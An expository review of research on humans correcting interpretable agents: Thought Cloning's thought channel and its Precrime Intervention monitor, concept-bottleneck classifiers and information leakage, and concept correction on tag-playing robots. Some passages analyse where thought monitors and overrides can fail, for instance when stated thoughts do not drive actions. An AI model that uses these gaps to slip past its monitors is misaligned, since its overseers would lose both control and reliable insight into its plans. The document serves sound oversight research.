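In *Thought Cloning*, Shengran Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to write a thought before every action. (A different Hu led the 2019 work on MiniRTS.) The name comes from behavioral cloning, the standard method of training an agent to copy recorded actions. Thought Cloning also trains the agent to copy recorded thoughts.

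The agent plays the hardest level of BabyAI, a gridworld with nine rooms. In each game, it gets a mission in English, such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". It sees only the seven-by-seven squares in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors, so it may have to search several rooms, some of them locked.

Hu and Clune hope eventually to train such agents on videos of people talking while they act, but in this experiment the thoughts came from a hand-written solver included with BabyAI. The solver keeps an internal list of what to do next, and the team used fixed rules to translate its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They recorded one million games, each with a mission and, for every step, an observation, a thought and an action. To imitate messy real data, they gave every step a 1% chance of being followed by a noisy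 stretch of one to six steps, with a random thought and random actions.

The agent has the same two halves as the other language-channel agents. Its *thought generator* (the instructor) reads the mission m, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought th. Its *action generator* (the executor) reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, and picks an action a. Training minimizes a loss with two parts, added up over all the steps t of a game:

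L = Σₜ [ −α · log T(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log A(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ) ]

T is the probability that the thought generator gives to the solver's thought, and A is the probability that the action generator gives to the solver's action. The weight α was 2, so errors in thoughts count twice as much as errors in actions. If T is 0.8 and A is 0.9, the loss for that step is 2 × 0.223 + 0.105, or about 0.55.

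Neither part of the loss measures whether the action fits the thought. The second part penalizes the action generator when its action differs from the solver's, and the thought is only one of the inputs the generator may use to predict the solver's action.

Hu and Clune compared the agent with several others on new games of the same level.

| Agent | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 91.2% |
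| Behavioral cloning, four times the parameters and twice the games | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning network, trained without the solver's thoughts | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 96.2% |

Thought Cloning failed less than half as often as ordinary behavioral cloning, and neither a larger network nor more data closed the gap, so the thoughts helped. But the behavioral cloning agent, which is essentially the action generator without thoughts, still completed 91.2% of the missions. The mission and the observations, which form the action generator's side path, are therefore enough to solve about nine games in ten. An action generator trained with thoughts may still come to depend on them, but it usually has enough information to make the same decision without them.

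### Why the correct thoughts had to be withdrawn

The agent's thoughts are unreliable early in training, so Hu and Clune used *teacher forcing*, in which the action generator receives the solver's correct thought instead of the agent's own. At first they used it throughout training. The agent did well in training but often failed in tests, where it had to rely on its own thoughts.

*Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) describes one such failure. The agent had to go to a purple door, put a blue box there, and then put a green box next to the door. At step 53, its thought changed too early to "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission", when it still had more of the maze to explore. It kept the same thought until step 2,880, when the game ran out of time. The agent had trained only with correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from an incorrect one.

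Hu and Clune then tried switching from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own all at once, partway through training, but the agent began writing nonsense such as "pickup door door". Steadily lowering the share of correct thoughts from 100% to 0% worked. On the same mission, the agent trained this way had the same premature thought at step 53, but it changed the thought to "open grey door to explore" at step 131 and completed the mission at step 624.

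The team found the problem by reading the agent's thoughts, which is a good argument for a readable channel. They fixed it by changing the training, without editing any thoughts while the agent ran, and the correction lasted.

The gradual withdrawal may also have made the agent harder to steer. Late in training, the action generator receives the agent's own thought, but the loss still compares its action with the solver's. Suppose the solver turns towards a green key while the agent's thought is "open red door to explore". The action generator lowers its loss by turning towards the key, which it can do using the mission and the observation. So when the agent's thought is wrong, training rewards the action generator for acting against it.

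Hu and Clune did not measure how strong this effect was. It may have been small, since most of the agent's thoughts were probably right by then, and in the trace above the agent recovered by forming a new thought rather than by acting against the old one. But in a version they discarded, which switched all at once, the agent's action could differ from its thought. At one step its thought was to pick up a blue box, but its action was "toggle", which opens and closes doors.

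### How often the agent declares what it will do

To test whether the thoughts were informative, Hu and Clune defined a Future Action Declaration Score. It measures the share of non-movement actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door, that the agent had declared in its thoughts beforehand. The agent's score was nearly perfect, both on missions like those in training and on much harder ones.

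This is useful to anyone monitoring the agent, but it is weak evidence about whether editing a thought would change the action. Two separate networks would also earn a high score if one were trained to copy the solver's thoughts and the other its actions. Both would learn from the same mission and observations, so the thoughts would usually match the actions. But editing a thought would not change the action, because the second network never receives the thought. Thought Cloning does connect its two halves, but the score can't be used to tell it apart from such a pair.

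The score also reflects how clean the data are. The solver's thoughts and actions come from one internal plan, so they almost always match. People who talk while playing a game also say unrelated things, and Hu and Clune expect noise such as requests that viewers subscribe to a channel. An agent that learned from such recordings might state its actions in advance much less reliably.

### Replacing the agent's thoughts with correct ones

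In the experiment closest to a person correcting the agent, Hu and Clune kept the trained action generator but replaced the agent's own thoughts with those of the solver, which served as an oracle. They then gave the agent missions of increasing difficulty, using two measures of difficulty.

*Behavioral difficulty* is the number of steps the solver needs, from about 20 to more than 500. *Cognitive difficulty* measures a mission's complexity. A mission gets one point for each instruction to go to an object, pick one up or open a door, two points for each instruction to put one object next to another, and one point for each ordering constraint. The mission with the two boxes and the purple door scores 6, with one point for going to the door, four for placing the boxes and one for "after". Training missions averaged 2.7, and the hardest test missions scored 9, a level that fewer than 2 in 10,000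 training missions would reach.

When the agent used its own thoughts, it succeeded less often as the missions grew harder, though it still did much better than behavioral cloning. When given the oracle's thoughts, the same action generator was nearly perfect, even on the hardest missions. Hu and Clune conclude that the agent's weakness is its planning, and that better thoughts would make it much more capable.

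The result also shows that the thoughts affect the actions, because changing only the thoughts let the agent complete missions it had been failing. Behavioral cloning fell furthest behind on these same missions, so the side path seems to be least adequate there and a correct thought most useful.

A person would find the oracle's job laborious. In an example 213-step game from the training data, the thought changes about once every nine steps. But if the agent is stuck on one thought, as in the trace with the blue box, a single replacement such as "open grey door to explore" might get it going again. Hu and Clune did not test occasional corrections like this, or any corrections supplied by people.

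### What a contrary thought would do

Hu and Clune take the oracle result as evidence that steering works, and write that one can "manually inject alternate thoughts to have the agents do what we wish". A later blog post, Vector Institute's *Thought Cloning* (2025), repeats the claim based on the same experiments. But the oracle plans for the mission the agent was given, so its thoughts, the mission and the observations all point to the same action. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can use helpful thoughts, but does not test what happens when a person wants it to do something other than its mission.

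To find out, an experimenter could give the agent the mission "pick up the green key", wait until a green key and a red ball are both in reach, and inject the thought "pickup red ball to complete pickup mission". If the agent takes the ball, the thought overrode the mission. If it takes the key, information from the side path overrode the thought. An action generator that gave more weight to the mission than to the thought would pass the oracle test but fail this one. Neither the paper nor *Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* reports such a test.

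In MiniRTS, Xu and colleagues' executor followed a saboteur's orders that made it lose. But it had been trained to obey, and its one fixed goal is never stated to it in words. Thought Cloning's action generator, by contrast, receives a written mission at every step, which can conflict directly with an injected thought.

The training data give a further reason for doubt. The solver always works towards the mission, so its real thoughts never contradict it. Contradictions occur only in the noisy stretches, where random actions accompany the random thought. In the 213-step example, the mission is about keys and a blue ball, but the thought "pickup green box to complete PutNext mission" appears, apparently as noise, followed by three left turns. The training data therefore contain no examples of an agent carrying out a thought that conflicts with its mission, though they contain some in which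 such a thought comes before aimless movement. Later in training, the action generator also learned to choose the solver's action when its own thought was wrong.

The agent might still obey, because "pickup red ball" is a familiar thought from other missions and the action generator may have learned what to do with those words whatever the mission is. An early version of the agent stayed on its blue-box thought for more than 2,800 steps, which suggests that its actions depended heavily on its thoughts. The final agent might or might not obey, and the experiment would be easy to run because Hu and Clune released the code, the trained model and the data.

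If the agent resists contrary thoughts, a person could try rewriting the mission instead. The agent trained on many different missions, and a new one would change the input to both of its halves, so the thought and the side path would agree again. The agent would still have to handle the change mid-game, when its memory is full of the old mission. This kind of correction would depend little on the thought channel, because a person can also rewrite the mission of a behavioral cloning agent.

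### Stopping the agent when it announces a forbidden act

Hu and Clune also tested Precrime Intervention, which stops the agent as soon as its thoughts reveal a plan to do something forbidden. It requires no retraining, so a user can choose the rules after the agent is trained and change them for each setting.

They tested three prohibitions: touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object that the mission asks for. For each, they measured the share of games in which the agent broke the rule, with and without the intervention, over five training runs. The intervention eliminated almost all violations. The third prohibition is the most demanding because the agent has learned to do exactly what it forbids.

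This is a stronger safety result than the one with oracle thoughts, since here the user's wishes conflict with the mission. But the monitor only halts the agent and never edits its thoughts. Halting doesn't require the agent to obey its thoughts, only to state the act in them early enough for the monitor to stop it. It would work just as well on the imaginary pair of separate networks, in which thoughts have no influence on actions.

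Halting the agent also leaves its mission unfinished. A supervisor who stops it from picking up a ball must still find a way to complete the rest of the mission. Under the third prohibition, there is no permitted way to finish, because the forbidden act is the mission itself. An experimenter could use the same set-up to test editing by replacing each forbidden thought with "explore unseen area", letting the agent continue, and counting how often it picks up the object anyway.

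## Correcting concepts in image classifiers

Researchers have tested edits to concept channels many times, mostly on image classifiers, beginning with Koh and colleagues in 2020. Every image in these tests comes with a correct answer and recorded concept values, so experimenters can count the errors a correction removes.

### Overwriting concepts on X-rays and birds

In their medical test, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, each with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and recorded values for ten concepts. Corrections came from these recorded values instead of a radiologist. The team first overwrote each concept alone on a separate set of X-rays and ranked the concepts by how much this improved the predicted grades. They then corrected concepts in that order for every X-ray in the test. Correcting the top two cut the typical error (root mean square) from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

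Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They did not test this with a radiologist.

The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wings". The oracle corrected related concepts together, since someone who looks at a wing can answer every question about its colour, and it chose these groups at random. Error again fell substantially, but only after the oracle had corrected several groups, because many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

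The bird results are optimistic for another reason. The individual labels were noisy, so the team gave every bird of a species the values that most of its photographs had. The oracle therefore gives the species' usual features, which a person who doesn't know the species cannot do. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept this way reduced the error to 0%. They also describe black terns with white underparts, which their classifier could get wrong if a person truthfully entered "white" instead of "black".

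Parts of the bird that the photograph doesn't show cause a similar problem. Koh and colleagues followed the common practice of setting concepts about hidden parts to 0, the value for "no". Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level.

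### Three ways to train the two networks

Koh and colleagues trained the encoder g and the label network f, which corresponds to an agent's action selector, in three ways. Independent training teaches f from the true concept values. Sequential training finishes g first and then teaches f from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimize

(error in the answer) + λ · (error in the concepts)

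where a small λ means that the answer matters more than the concepts. The errors before any correction were as follows.

| Training | X-ray error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Independent training gave the best results on X-rays once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts, and corrections also worked best with it on birds, although it looks like a poor choice in this table. Its label network learned from true concept values, which are what a corrector supplies. The other label networks learned from the encoder's predictions, including their regular mistakes, so true values are less like their training inputs. When the team trained a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, correcting its concepts slightly increased the error.

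The form of the concept values also affects how well correction works. The joint bird model passes on raw scores instead of probabilities, so no number obviously stands for "yes". Koh and colleagues used a score near the top of the range seen in training. A version that passed on probabilities had a higher error before correction (22.4% instead of 19.9%) but responded better to corrections.

### How a true correction can destroy information

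In a hypothetical example, a classifier has one concept, "black wings", and must tell apart two equally common species that both have black wings. Answering "yes" for both does not distinguish them. But joint training can teach the encoder to output 0.6 for the first species and 0.7 for the second, and the label network to answer "second species" whenever the value is above 0.65. The classifier is then always right, although both values appear to mean only "probably black wings".

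A person now sees that a bird of the first species has black wings and changes 0.6 to 1. The new value is true, but it is above 0.65, so the answer changes from right to wrong. If the person corrects every photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

This hidden information is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

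Here y is the answer, c the plain yes-or-no value, ĉ the predicted value and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing whether the predicted value is 0.6 or 0.7 leaves none, so one bit leaks. A predicted value can also leak information about other concepts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes may help a model compensate for its own errors.

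According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that label networks exploit such information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one demonstration, in which a model must tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two active concepts. Graded concept values preserve some of the image's structure, so the model can separate the other eight digits, which yes-or-no values for two digits would not allow. The 2022 paper also shows high accuracy with concepts unrelated to the answer.

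Leakage may explain some cases in which corrections increase a model's error. On photographs of skin disease, Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, regardless of which concepts they corrected first. They suspect the causes were leakage and a concept list too short for the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that error can rise when an oracle corrects several concepts, and attributes this to leakage.

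The simplest remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the label network receives it. Shin and colleagues found that this raised the error before any correction, but the gap to the unrounded model closed quickly when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. The method in the 2025 paper instead penalizes extra information in the concept values during training. At low and medium penalty strengths, the resulting model responded better to corrections than the other models compared, especially when the oracle corrected only some of the concepts.

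Neither remedy adds missing concepts to the list. With rounded values, the classifier in the example would be right only half the time, with or without corrections, until someone added a concept on which the two species differ.

### Which concept to correct first

Correcting all 112 concepts for every photograph is impractical, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared a random order with several rules. One simple rule starts with the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. On bird photographs, this rule halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 for the random order.

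Another rule estimates how much a correction would change the answer:

s = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the current prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept set to 0 and to 1, and D measures how far apart two predictions are. This rule worked best on the skin photographs, though its lead over the random order was smaller there. Even with every concept corrected, about 29% of the skin diagnoses were still wrong.

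Both rules rely on the encoder's estimates, so they can overlook a concept that the encoder predicts confidently but wrongly. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the largest errors first, which requires knowing the true concept values in advance. This worked exceptionally well on every dataset, so a person who notices obvious mistakes might make useful corrections that the rules miss.

### Making one correction go further

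An ordinary override changes one concept and leaves related ones alone. If a person confirms that a bird has white wings, the predicted probability of a white belly stays the same, although the two often go together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction, without changing any value the person supplied. The updated values also determine which concept to ask about next, so the person isn't asked about one that the model can now infer.

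With realignment, their sequentially trained classifier needed about 16 corrections on birds to reach 93.9% accuracy, the same accuracy it had with every concept corrected. Without realignment, it needed about 24. On a set of animal photographs, realignment reduced the number of corrections needed to reach 98% from 19 to 12. It helped less on photographs of celebrities, where there were only eight concepts and they were rather noisy.

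The added network learns which concepts usually occur together, so it is likely to help least with unusual cases. A mistaken correction could also spread to concepts that the model had read correctly. Singhi and colleagues used only true values for corrections, so they did not test this.

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reuse corrections on later images. Its concept bottleneck memory model, first presented in 2023, stores each correction with the encoder's internal description of the image. When a new image has a similar enough description, the model applies the stored correction. The team sets the similarity threshold as loosely as it can without reducing accuracy on known data.

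The tests used bird images and two versions of the odd-or-even digit task. One version left out 95% of the training examples of the digit 9. In the other, colour was a misleading clue during training. The "matched images" are those to which the model applied a stored correction.

| Accuracy of the final answer | Birds | Rare digit | Misleading colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched images, no memory | 5.0% | 22.5% | 20.1% |
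| Matched images, with memory | 88.7% | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| All images, no memory | 64.8% | 91.2% | 68.6% |
| All images, with memory | 69.1% | 94.0% | 74.9% |
| All images, retrained on the corrected data instead | 74.7% | 91.8% | 88.1% |

Stored corrections work very well where they apply, but they apply to few images. Judging from the bird figures, only about one image in twenty matched a stored correction. The bird test was also easy for a memory, because the new images were distorted copies of photographs the simulated person had already corrected. The digit tests are better evidence that a correction can transfer to a different image.

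Retraining did better on two of the three tasks, and much better where colour was misleading. A memory takes less computation to update, and a user can inspect it and delete wrong corrections. Steinmann and colleagues assume that corrections are right, and warn that a malicious user could store false ones that affect later answers.

### Correctors who make mistakes

Koh and colleagues' bird encoder mispredicts only 3.4% of concepts, or about four of the 112 for each photograph. A person who checked all 112 and was wrong 5% of the time would leave between five and six errors, more than before. A fallible corrector therefore has to leave most values unchanged to improve the result.

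In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to decide when to ask a person about a concept. For bird images, they simulated fallible people using the original annotators' recorded certainty. The model that asked these people about concepts did no better than one that never asked about concepts. In *REC-CBM* (2026), which grades written answers, true corrections improved the grading, while random and deliberately wrong ones made it steadily worse.

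*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real people. Its 705 participants either judged whether emails were fraudulent or distinguished between two species of sparrow. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts as well. The model was wrong on two of each person's ten items, and the person always made the final decision.

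| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| With the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| With answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |

People who could edit the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could edit never did. In the sparrow task, excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But people who choose to edit may be more careful anyway, and excluding the non-editors made no difference in the email task.

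People were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but a good encoder gets far more concepts right than wrong. If it got 6 of 60 sparrow concepts wrong, people editing at the rates in the table would fix 2 and introduce 2 to 3 new errors. Their edits would improve the list only if the encoder got more than about 13% of the sparrow concepts wrong, or 29% of the email concepts. This calculation treats every edit as a final correction, but some were probably experiments to see how the answer would change. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that people edited less as they got used to a model, and that they edited more and undid more of their edits when the model was inaccurate.

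### From a single answer to a sequence of actions

Correcting an image classifier does not affect the next photograph it receives, but correcting an agent can change its action and therefore what it observes next. When the supervisor in the earlier example makes the delivery van brake, the next camera image shows a stopped van close to a pedestrian, and the encoder has to interpret that image. If the van rarely stopped so close to pedestrians in training, the encoder may make more mistakes, and the action selector may have learned little about what to do next.

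Mistakes also add up differently in agents than in classifiers. A classifier with 95% accuracy after correction gets 95 of 100 answers right. An agent with the same accuracy at each step succeeds only 36% of the time if it needs 20 correct actions in a row and cannot recover from a mistake. An agent that can recover will do better, so its result depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

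The rules for choosing which concept to correct would also need to change, because they consider only the immediate answer. A concept that barely affects the van's next action may determine which street it is on a minute later. Partial correction can also do harm, for example if a person corrects one concept but leaves a related one wrong, and the action selector receives a combination that was not in its training data. This can make one answer wrong in a classifier, but in an agent the resulting action also affects the next state.

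## Correcting concepts in a robot game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues used an oracle to correct the concepts of agents playing a team version of tag. They trained the agents in simulation, then used the same networks to control real robots. On the robots, correction raised one agent's win rate from 25% to 95%, but it did not help another agent, which had a shorter list of concepts and a side path.

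### Two teams and five concepts

Defenders guard a spot at the top of the map. Attackers start in the lower half and try to reach it. A robot can tag an opponent that is close and roughly in front of it. The defenders learn how to play, while the attackers follow one of three scripts: they drive up the left side, drive up the right side or act at random. Each team has two, three or five members. A defender gains reward for tagging an attacker and for winning, and loses reward for missing a tag, getting tagged, losing or not facing an opponent.

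| Concept | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether an opponent is within 0.8 map units and 36 degrees of straight ahead | Yes or no for each opponent |
| Strategy | The attackers' script | Left, right or random |
| Target | The opponent this defender is pursuing | One opponent |
| Orientation | The angle to an opponent | A number for each opponent |
| Position | The distance to an opponent | A number for each opponent |

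Four of these concepts describe the situation, but the target concept describes the defender's own plan, so overriding it is closer to giving an order than to correcting a description. In training, a program sets the target to the nearest attacker and changes it only after someone tags that attacker, so that a defender halfway between two attackers doesn't keep switching.

The team compared three kinds of agent. The *hard* model's action selector receives all five concepts and nothing else. The *soft* model has only range, strategy and target, plus a residual layer of unnamed numbers (23 in the two-a-side game) that can store other information. The baseline has no concepts, only 128 unnamed numbers. During training, the hard and soft models receive an extra penalty for wrong concept values.

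At every step of the game, an oracle compares each concept with its true value and replaces any that are wrong. In the soft model, it can correct only the three named concepts.

### Whitening the side path

The soft model's residual layer might copy the concepts, and overriding a concept would not change the copy. To discourage copying, Zabounidis and colleagues applied *whitening*, a step that removes correlations between numbers. Chen, Bei and Rudin had used it in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) to align the internal axes of image classifiers with named concepts.

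Whitening takes the concept and residual values X from a batch of observations, subtracts their averages μ, and rotates and rescales the result:

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

D holds the directions in which the values vary together, and Λ holds the amount of variation along each direction. An exact calculation gives every value the same variance and removes all correlation between them. The tag agents use a quick approximation with two rounds, so some correlation can remain.

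Even exact whitening removes only linear relationships. Let c be −1 when an opponent is to the left, 0 when it is straight ahead and 1 when it is to the right, each a third of the time. Let the residual r be 0 when the opponent is straight ahead and 1 when it is on either side. Both c and c · r average 0, so c and r are uncorrelated. But r still reveals whether the opponent is straight ahead, which a robot needs to know before it tries a tag. If a person corrects c from 1 to 0, r stays at 1, still indicating that the opponent is to one side, and the action selector may not attempt the tag.

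The group later measured how much this matters for image classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) gave bird classifiers true concepts, concepts from another photograph chosen at random, or a random residual.

| Bird classifier | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
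| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Untreated residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Whitened residual | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Penalty on shared information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The concepts contain everything this task requires, so a classifier that relied on them would almost always fail when given random ones. The whitened classifier was still right 60% of the time, which means its residual contains a lot of concept information. The method in the last row did much better. It penalises an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only if the concepts and residual are fully independent. Both methods reached 96% with true concepts, so testing them only with correct values would not have revealed the difference.

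Another of their tests is closer to the soft model because its list of concepts was incomplete. The classifier sorted pictures into 100 classes, but the concepts named only 20 broad groups. When given the true concepts, the whitened classifier reached 68% accuracy, compared with 72% for the untreated one and 83% for the one trained with a penalty on shared information. These classifiers were trained differently from the tag agents, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they give reason not to assume that whitening kept the soft model's residual free of concept information.

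### What correction added

The win rates below are those of the defending team. The simulated ones average two training runs, with 100 test games for each policy.

| Game | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 a side | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 a side | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 a side | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
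| Real robots, 2 a side | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

In simulation, having the concepts mattered much more than correcting them. The hard model beat both other models by a wide margin in every game. Correction added one point in the smallest game and eight in the largest, where the hard model misread the attackers' strategy 14% of the time, compared with 7% in the smallest. The pattern is plausible, but Zabounidis and colleagues found that none of the gains from correction in simulation were statistically significant.

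The soft model's results depended heavily on luck in training. In the two-a-side game, some runs did about as well as the hard model and others did far worse, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs. With five a side, it never learned to play well.

The team trained hard models with fewer concepts to find out which ones the game requires. A model with only orientation and position won 80% of two-a-side games, nearly as many as the model with all five concepts. A model with only range, strategy and target won 23%. The soft model has those same three concepts plus a residual layer, and it won 51%, so the residual layer accounts for the difference, presumably by carrying some of the missing information about angles and distances.

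### Moving to real robots

Policies trained in simulation often fail on real machines, a problem that *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reviews at length. In the game of tag, the real robots drove, accelerated and responded to commands differently from the simulated ones. A tagged robot vanishes in the simulation, but a real one is an obstacle until it leaves the field.

The hard model's encoder performed badly. Its error rate rose from 7% to 53% for strategy and from 20% to 92% for target, although guessing between two attackers would be wrong only half the time. Its root mean square error in orientation rose from 18 degrees to 107. Always predicting "straight ahead" would give a slightly lower error if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction. Only range remained accurate, with a 4% error rate, but that may mean little, since always predicting "no" would usually be right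 if the robot is rarely in range of anyone.

The hard model won 25% of its games with these values and 95% when they were replaced with true ones. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that most of the damage from the move was in the encoder. The argument is good because the hard model has no side path. Its action depends only on the concepts, f(c̄), so an oracle that corrects them all removes every effect of the encoder's mistakes. If the action selector's commands had also stopped working, for example because the real wheels turned too slowly, true concepts would not have produced so many wins.

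Simulated attackers move and turn faster than the real robots, and Zabounidis and colleagues think this is why the corrected model won more often on real robots (95%) than in simulation (84%). The real-robot result therefore shows that the action selector remained good enough against slower opponents, but it could have lost some skill without this showing in the results.

The baseline's 35% has a different explanation. It had learned to drive in circles and try to tag constantly, whatever its opponents did, so a change in how they moved would have little effect on its performance.

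### Which differences are larger than chance

Each real-robot figure comes from 20 games, so 25% is five wins and 95% is nineteen. Fisher's exact test, which the team also used, gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. The uncorrected and corrected hard models together won 24 of 40 games. If correction had no effect, those wins would be spread at random over the two sets of 20, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 and 19 would be about 1 in 100,000.

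| Comparison on the real robots | Wins out of 20 | Probability by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: no correction and all five concepts | 5 and 19 | 0.001% |
| No concepts and fully corrected hard model | 7 and 19 | 0.01% |
| No concepts and uncorrected hard model | 7 and 5 | 73% |
| Soft: no correction and correction | 2 and 0 | 49% |
| No concepts and corrected soft model | 7 and 0 | 0.8% |
| Hard: no correction and only range, strategy, target | 5 and 4 | 100% |
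| Hard: no correction and only orientation, position | 5 and 16 | 0.1% |
| Hard: no correction and all but strategy | 5 and 12 | 5% |
| Hard: all five concepts and all but strategy | 19 and 12 | 2% |
| Hard: all but strategy and only orientation, position | 12 and 16 | 30% |

Full correction clearly helped this policy. A model that truly wins 10% of its games would lose 20 in a row about one time in eight, so the soft model's fall from 10% to 0% does not show that correction harmed it. The baseline's apparent lead over the uncorrected hard model could easily be luck too. The results near 5% and 2% call for caution, because the table makes ten comparisons and some could look significant by chance.

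Zabounidis and colleagues don't report how much the real-robot results vary between training runs, so another hard model trained in the same way might need more correction or benefit less from it. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) ran 50 real-robot trials for each task, policy and condition, but notes that its intervals still leave out this variation.

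### Why correction did not help the soft model

Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the soft model's residual layer carried information from the observations that had been distorted by the move to real robots. The oracle could correct range, strategy and target, but not the residual, which has no named concepts whose values the oracle could look up. In the earlier notation, the action was f(c̄, r(o)) with a correct c̄ and a faulty r(o).

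Even perfect whitening could not have prevented this. Whitening is meant to stop the residual from copying concepts on the list, but the soft model's residual was supposed to carry the concepts missing from it. Those were orientation and position, which matter most for winning.

However, the soft model has a side path, while the hard model lets the oracle correct two more concepts, angles and distances. As a partial check, the team also ran the hard model with corrections to range, strategy and target only. It won 20% of those games, compared with 25% without any correction, so correcting these three concepts didn't help even a model without a side path. The soft model may have failed because the oracle couldn't correct its angles and distances. In that case, it would have failed in the same way if its concept list had included them but the oracle hadn't been allowed to correct them. To isolate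 the effect of the side path, an experimenter could give a model all five concepts and a residual layer, and then correct all five.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues ran this kind of test on image classifiers. They added specks of noise to photographs that a person could still read, and then corrected the concepts. In classifiers without a side path, each override replaces an encoder's value with a fixed one. With every concept corrected, these classifiers did as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones. A design that passes extra unnamed information to the later stage did significantly worse on noisy photographs, even with every concept corrected. The team calls this *leakage poisoning* because an unfamiliar input corrupts the unnamed information, and overriding the concepts doesn't remove the corruption.

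This is good evidence that a side path can cause the failure that Zabounidis and colleagues suspected, although it doesn't show that one caused it in their robots. But when the list of concepts was too short, designs with a side path were much more accurate on ordinary photographs than designs without one. Likewise, in the two-a-side simulation, the soft model was much more accurate than a hard model with the same three concepts.

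Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM, which multiplies the unnamed part of each concept by 1 − H, where H is the encoder's uncertainty about the concept in bits. The unnamed part disappears when the predicted probability is 0.5, because H is then 1, and almost all of it remains when the probability is near 0 or 1. This works because the noisy photographs made the encoder less certain. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, corrected MixCEM models beat the older design by up to about 48%. Some still fell short of their accuracy on clean photographs.

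The method would need changes for the tag robots. Orientation and position are continuous numbers without a yes-or-no probability, so the encoder would have to output its uncertainty about them in another form. Its uncertainty would also have to be high when it is wrong. If the encoder assigned high probability to the wrong attacker, the unnamed information would stay switched on.

### When more correction seems to do less

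The real-robot results with partial corrections look paradoxical because the hard model won less often when the oracle corrected more concepts. Its win rate was 80% when only orientation and position were corrected, but 60% when the oracle also corrected range and target, leaving only strategy uncorrected. Correcting strategy as well brought the win rate to 95%.

Zabounidis and colleagues offer two reasons. Correcting range and target made the encoder predict strategy less accurately, which reduced wins. When the oracle corrected only orientation and position, the robots collided more often, which made opponents easier to tag. If the second reason is right, some of the 80% came from collisions that happened to favour the defenders.

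Correcting one concept can worsen the prediction of another. An override replaces values downstream of the encoder and its memory, so it can affect later predictions only by changing what happens in the game. For example, suppose the encoder recognises an attack up the left side from the way two attackers drive together. A defender with the correct target and range tags one of them early. The next observations show one attacker leaving the field and another driving alone, which matches that pattern less well. The encoder now predicts "right", and the remaining defender heads for the wrong side.

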